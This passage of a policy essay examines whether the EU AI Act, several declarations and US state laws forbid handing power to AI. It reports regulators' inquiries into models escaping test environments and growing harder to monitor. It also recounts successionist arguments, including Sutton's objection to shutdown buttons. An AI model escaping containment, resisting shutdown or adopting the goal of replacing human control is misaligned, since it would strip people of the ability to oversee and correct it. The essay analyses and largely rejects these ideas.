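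Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October, the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. Its questions also covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

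Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, because both incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) seems to protect the companies, since it excludes testing before release. Its exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission, because it concerns deliberate trials and these escapes were accidents. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A court that reasoned as in *Google Spain* might side with the Commission, although an express exclusion is harder to get around than a vague phrase.

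*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". As of 6 December, the Act's first test on loss of control had therefore led to questions to the companies but no ruling or fine.

### A model meant to take over

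A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU would not breach the Act merely by announcing that the model is meant to take over from humanity. Under Article 3(12), sales and promotional statements help establish an AI system's "intended purpose", but this mainly determines whether the system is high-risk, and taking over from humanity is not on the list of high-risk uses.

Article 55 is the regulator's best option if the model counts as posing systemic risk. The company advertised a takeover, so it could hardly claim that one was unforeseeable. It might argue that replacing humanity wouldn't be a *negative* effect on society, but a court could hardly accept that if it read the Act in light of its purpose clause, as a law to promote human-centric AI. The Commission could demand safeguards and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw the model from the market.

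But the company might satisfy the Commission by making the model easy to control and shut down, while still hoping that people would one day choose to hand over power to AI. The Act regulates the model's risks and has no rule against holding or advertising successionist views. Article 55 wouldn't apply to a model that was below the threshold and hadn't been designated by the Commission.

If the company keeps the model in-house, whether the Act applies depends on where and how the company uses it. No article applies if the company is in California, never offers the model in the EU and produces nothing that anyone uses there. A company in Europe that used the model solely for scientific research could rely on the exemption in Article 2(6), even if the research was about building humanity's successor. If it used the model to run its own business, any high-risk use, such as selecting job applicants,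 would fall under Article 14 from December 2027. Whether Article 55 applied to the model itself would depend on how the dispute about recital 97 is resolved. Criminal law would cover hacking by people at the company, but it wouldn't require the company to assess the risk of a takeover beforehand.

In the last version, the company supplies the model to governments that lawfully delegate more to it each year. The Act excludes systems used only by armies or intelligence services. For civilian uses such as welfare, policing and asylum, Article 14 will require that officials be able to oversee the system. Article 27 will also require many public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. Both duties apply from December 2027. They concern one system or use at a time, and no article limits how much a government may delegate in total.

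The company itself would still have to comply with Article 55, and "the society as a whole" is broad enough to include a slow transfer of government to machines. The Code also mentions risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power, so the Commission could ask the company to consider them. The Code's definition of loss of control is less useful here, because ministers who could switch the model off at any time but never wanted to would not have lost control in that sense.

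If a member state went further and gave an AI system permanent power in place of its parliament, the EU treaties would be a more serious obstacle than the AI Act. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists democracy among the EU's founding values, and Article 7 allows the other governments to suspend a state's voting rights once they have agreed unanimously that it has seriously and persistently violated those values. A violation would be easier to establish if the state abolished elections than if it kept holding them while its ministers signed whatever the system drafted.

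## Should the commitment be written out?

No article of the AI Act and no clause in the other three texts plainly forbids people from handing the world over to AI. Since 2025, campaigners, a prime minister and several American states have tried to write something more explicit.

Supporters of an explicit rule have a practical reason to want one, because some influential people in AI don't accept that humans should stay in charge. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with a writer on Silicon Valley's culture, reports the guest's worry that safety policy is hard to advance when prominent people can't agree even on that. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks that few people favour AI over humanity but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. With an explicit rule, anyone who wanted a handover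 to AI would have to argue openly for changing it.

### A declaration, a statement and a proposed compact

On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the Asilomar Principles, announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its backers include faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations, according to the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The 908 individual signatories range from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

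Unlike the four older texts, the declaration mentions successionists. Its preamble rejects a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decision-making roles, and adds that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Its drafters had clearly considered succession.

The first principle begins, "Humanity must remain in control." The next sentence repeats Asilomar Principle 16 almost word for word, which on its own would bring back the consent gap. But another principle requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming society, which excludes a handover by a president or a company acting alone. Under a third, AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". A majority could therefore delegate a great deal to AI, but apparently not permanently. However, this last principle applies to "AI development", so it may not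 cover a parliament that amends its constitution to hand power to AI.

The declaration also covers takeover, since it opposes systems designed to copy themselves or resist shutdown. It has less on gradual displacement, although one principle is that AI should "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is much shorter. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Nobody has the job of deciding when these conditions are met.

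If the ban ended, the first condition would still offer some protection against a takeover, because a system that seized power would hardly be controllable. But the statement has no rule for what happens after the ban ends. People could build a superintelligence that obeyed them perfectly and then vote to put it in charge. The ban also doesn't cover weaker systems that might gradually take over lending, budgets and small claims.

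Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, went further on 30 November 2026, telling a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. His immediate concern is AI that improves itself without human direction.

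"Always" leaves no obvious room for a handover, even a popular one. But the first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is less strict. It requires that "AI does what we want", which an AI government might do if people wanted to be governed by it. It also requires that people can tell when AI is going wrong and "step in", so they would need to keep the power to take back control. The other guardrails concern openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. No government has signed a compact yet.

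The newer *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, still a public draft, is written for individuals. It opens with a commitment to the dignity and worth of "every natural human person". People will be able to sign the letter or take the oath, which would bind them in conscience.

### American laws on AI personhood

The most explicit rules already in force are American state laws that deny AI legal personhood. UNESCO recommended the same in 2021, using the term "legal personality."

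In 2022, Idaho became the first state to bar AI from legal personhood. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) prohibits granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements", but lets corporations keep theirs. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars any governmental entity from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it. The ban covers the courts and the legislature itself, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) filed by the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group that wants a court to strike the law down.

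AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states with such bans, adding North Dakota and Tennessee. That count is probably too high. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and passed a general definition of "person" instead. Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, is also a definition. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, it clarifies that "person" in the state's code doesn't include AI, software or machines. Such a definition governs how courts read existing laws, but it doesn't prevent the legislature from giving AI systems rights in a new one.

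Some legislators have motives related to succession. Tennessee's sponsors pointed to companies that had appointed AI chief executives and to candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Other legislators mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software. In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel is preparing a bill under which AI could not be a person or be used to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

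An AI system may not need personhood to control an economy. A company is a legal person, and AI Frontiers notes that the laws don't settle whether a non-person can run one. An AI system in charge of a large company could control land, factories and money that the company legally owned. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would have closed part of this gap by barring AI from holding corporate office, but none was among the laws that AI Frontiers counted in September 2026. In November, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that Ohio's legislators were running out of time.

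A proposal in California is narrower but closer to the problem of gradual displacement. A state lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write the state's laws, according to WVXU's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Such a ban would reserve a task of government for people, whatever the legal status of AI.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it forbids | May humans consent to a handover? | Can the rule change? |
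|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Nobody legally | Loss of control, irreversible loss of agency, AI personhood and, for now, superintelligence | To delegation, but apparently not a permanent one | The superintelligence ban has two conditions for ending; the other rules have no review clause |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody; signatories want a ban | Developing superintelligence | No rule once the ban ends | Yes, on two conditions |
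| Burnham's proposal | Nobody yet | Loss of control | Apparently not | No agreed text yet |
| Idaho and Utah laws | Public authorities in each state | Legal personhood for AI | No rule | By ordinary repeal; no expiry date |
| North Dakota and Tennessee laws | Courts and officials applying state law | Nothing directly; they define "person" | No rule | By ordinary amendment |

None of these rules mentions human extinction, although the Statement on Superintelligence lists it among the dangers that justify a ban. Most of the rules protect control, meaning the practical ability to direct or stop AI. The declaration comes closest to protecting authority as well, because it limits what people may do with that control.

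### Would a worthy successor matter more?

Successionists object to the aim of these texts, so better wording would not answer their objection. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an invitation-only symposium on the subject in New York in September 2025. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised it, calls the goal a "worthy successor". An article about an earlier event, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, defines this as an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". Faggella told the article's reporter that he wasn't interested in AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity", which is almost exactly the kind of AI that Recital 6 of the AI Act describes.

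Faggella argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it now but might not be its best carrier. If AI could spread consciousness much further and create forms of happiness and value that people can't imagine, he asks why people shouldn't let it. He thinks it would be arbitrary to tie all moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". A researcher from a large AI company told a Vox reporter that even human extinction would be acceptable, because AI systems learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

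Richard Sutton, the successionist who attended the Asilomar conference and has since won the Turing Award, compares AIs to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he says parents wouldn't want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." The comparison gives some reason to oppose a permanent off-switch for a conscious being. But parents who let a child grow up don't give it power over all their neighbours, and the police can still stop an adult who attacks people.

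The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful case in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argues that if people can give future generations a much better world while sacrificing comparatively little themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He thinks it may soon be possible to create artificial creatures with any physical and mental traits people choose, including traits that would give them better lives than humans have. He concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that those creatures could use the planet's resources.

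The argument depends on two assumptions that people can reject. One is that artificial creatures would have lives that go well or badly for them. If they felt nothing, replacing humanity would benefit nobody. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander takes a middle position and considers what would make AI successors acceptable. He cares whether they would be conscious and have art and philosophy, and he would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly distinct individuals.

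The other assumption is that the loss would be small. For someone who cares about human beings and wants their families, languages and cities to continue, the end of humanity is an enormous loss. Successionists may call this a prejudice. Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for much the same attitude.

But people can favour their own kind without proving that humans are superior. Vox's reporter argues that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". In his earlier essay *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would be better without humans. He thought it would be reasonable for humans to take their own side. A contributor to *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a LessWrong forum discussion, imagines an engineered forest with glowing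 mushrooms, no mosquitoes and bears that never attack anyone. The contributor would love to have one such forest, but wouldn't want it to replace every existing forest.

This reply has a limit, because people have also used loyalty to their own group to excuse terrible treatment of others. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not starve someone else's. Similarly, people may refuse to give up their place in the world, but that wouldn't entitle them to be cruel to conscious AI systems.

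The reply also affects how lawmakers should word a commitment. The EU's expert group based its approach on the "unique" moral status of human beings, which successionists can dispute. Burnham's sentence requires only that humans keep control and makes no claim about their moral status, so someone could support it while believing that future AI systems will deserve a great deal of moral concern.

### Animals, nature and AI systems

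Not everyone who dislikes human-centric wording wants AI to take over. In *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Andrea Owe and Seth Baum examined academic research, statements of AI ethics principles and a selection of AI projects. They found that the field gives nonhumans limited and inconsistent attention, and that most of this attention comes from research on the moral status of AI itself. They want AI ethics to value animals and the rest of nature for their own sake, not only for their usefulness to people.

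Liebman makes this criticism of the personhood laws more sharply. He calls them a reaction to campaigns for animals and nature, and notes that they deny personhood to chimpanzees and rivers while keeping it for corporations. In his view, treating everything nonhuman as a nonperson makes it easier to exploit and harm. A proposed ban in Washington state supports his account of the motive. A legislator introduced it after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights, and it lists AI alongside atmospheric gases and weather (The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

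A ban on AI government doesn't have to claim that only humans matter. A legislature could forbid transferring government to AI and still give rivers a guardian or animals better protection. An AI government wouldn't necessarily help animals either, since it might care about them less than people do. Owe and Baum's criticism is a good reason to leave animals out of AI laws and to avoid statements that only humans matter, but not a reason to permit a handover.

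AI systems are the difficult case, since their interests could directly conflict with human control. The Pro-Human Declaration tries to avoid this conflict by opposing the design of systems that would "deserve personhood". If developers never built such a system, humans would wrong nobody by staying in charge. But developers could build one by accident, and scientists don't agree on how to recognise one.

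### Binding later generations

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review that none of the personhood laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He fears that officials will treat the question as closed. In 1996, Congress barred the US disease control agency from promoting gun control. It didn't ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%.

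AI Frontiers adds that the bans could weaken human control, because an AI agent with its own goals might behave better if it could own property and lose it as a punishment. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have developed this idea. The article also warns that AI systems with property rights could accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, and that if AI systems could vote, a company could create millions of new voters by copying them. It suggests narrow bans, for example on AI voting, until people know more.

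Rost proposes a ten-year expiry date, or a compulsory review if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Either would answer most of the objection to personhood laws. Britain did something similar for animals when it set up a committee to advise Parliament on sentience.

The same objection doesn't apply to a ban on handing over power, because later generations can repeal the ban. They couldn't repeal permanent AI rule, so someone who worries about binding the future should worry much more about the handover. A successionist could answer that a ban would delay better lives and that conscious AI systems might suffer in the meantime. Those are reasons to review the ban and to protect AI systems from cruelty, but they don't justify a decision that nobody could correct if the successor turned out to be unworthy.

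Lawmakers could therefore treat the two questions separately, reviewing AI's legal status every ten years and forbidding any transfer of public power to AI that people can't take back. The ban would close the consent gap for permanent handovers while leaving voters free to delegate. It would still handle gradual displacement poorly unless someone checked regularly that people could do the work themselves, because a legal right to take power back is of little use once nobody knows how to exercise that power.

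### Vague wording as the price of agreement

The last objection is political. A clause against AI replacing humanity might have put off some signatories or delayed more urgent rules on privacy and discrimination. The Asilomar organisers and UNESCO both needed wording that nearly everyone could accept. "Human-centric" suits such negotiations because governments can agree on it without agreeing about the distant future.

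The support for the newer texts partly answers this. The declaration explicitly mentions the replacement of humanity, and it was still supported by both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Tennessee's legislators passed their definition by 93 to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the campaign's own polling, 64% agreed with the Statement on Superintelligence and only 5% supported the status quo.

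Some of this agreement is looser than it looks, though. In another version of the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, also used the word "spirit" and added its own statement about workers. In a poll for the declaration, 80% of 1,004 likely voters chose keeping humans in charge with strong oversight, but the main alternative was fast, lightly regulated AI. Nobody asked them whether a majority should be able to hand over power permanently.

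Governments may be harder to persuade than campaigners. Japan had reservations about UNESCO's line on legal personality, and Burnham will need the agreement of states that are competing to build the most powerful systems. Those states could probably agree to "human-centric" again quickly. They would find it harder to promise never to give an AI system power that people can't take back, but a government that refused would have to explain why it wanted to keep that option.
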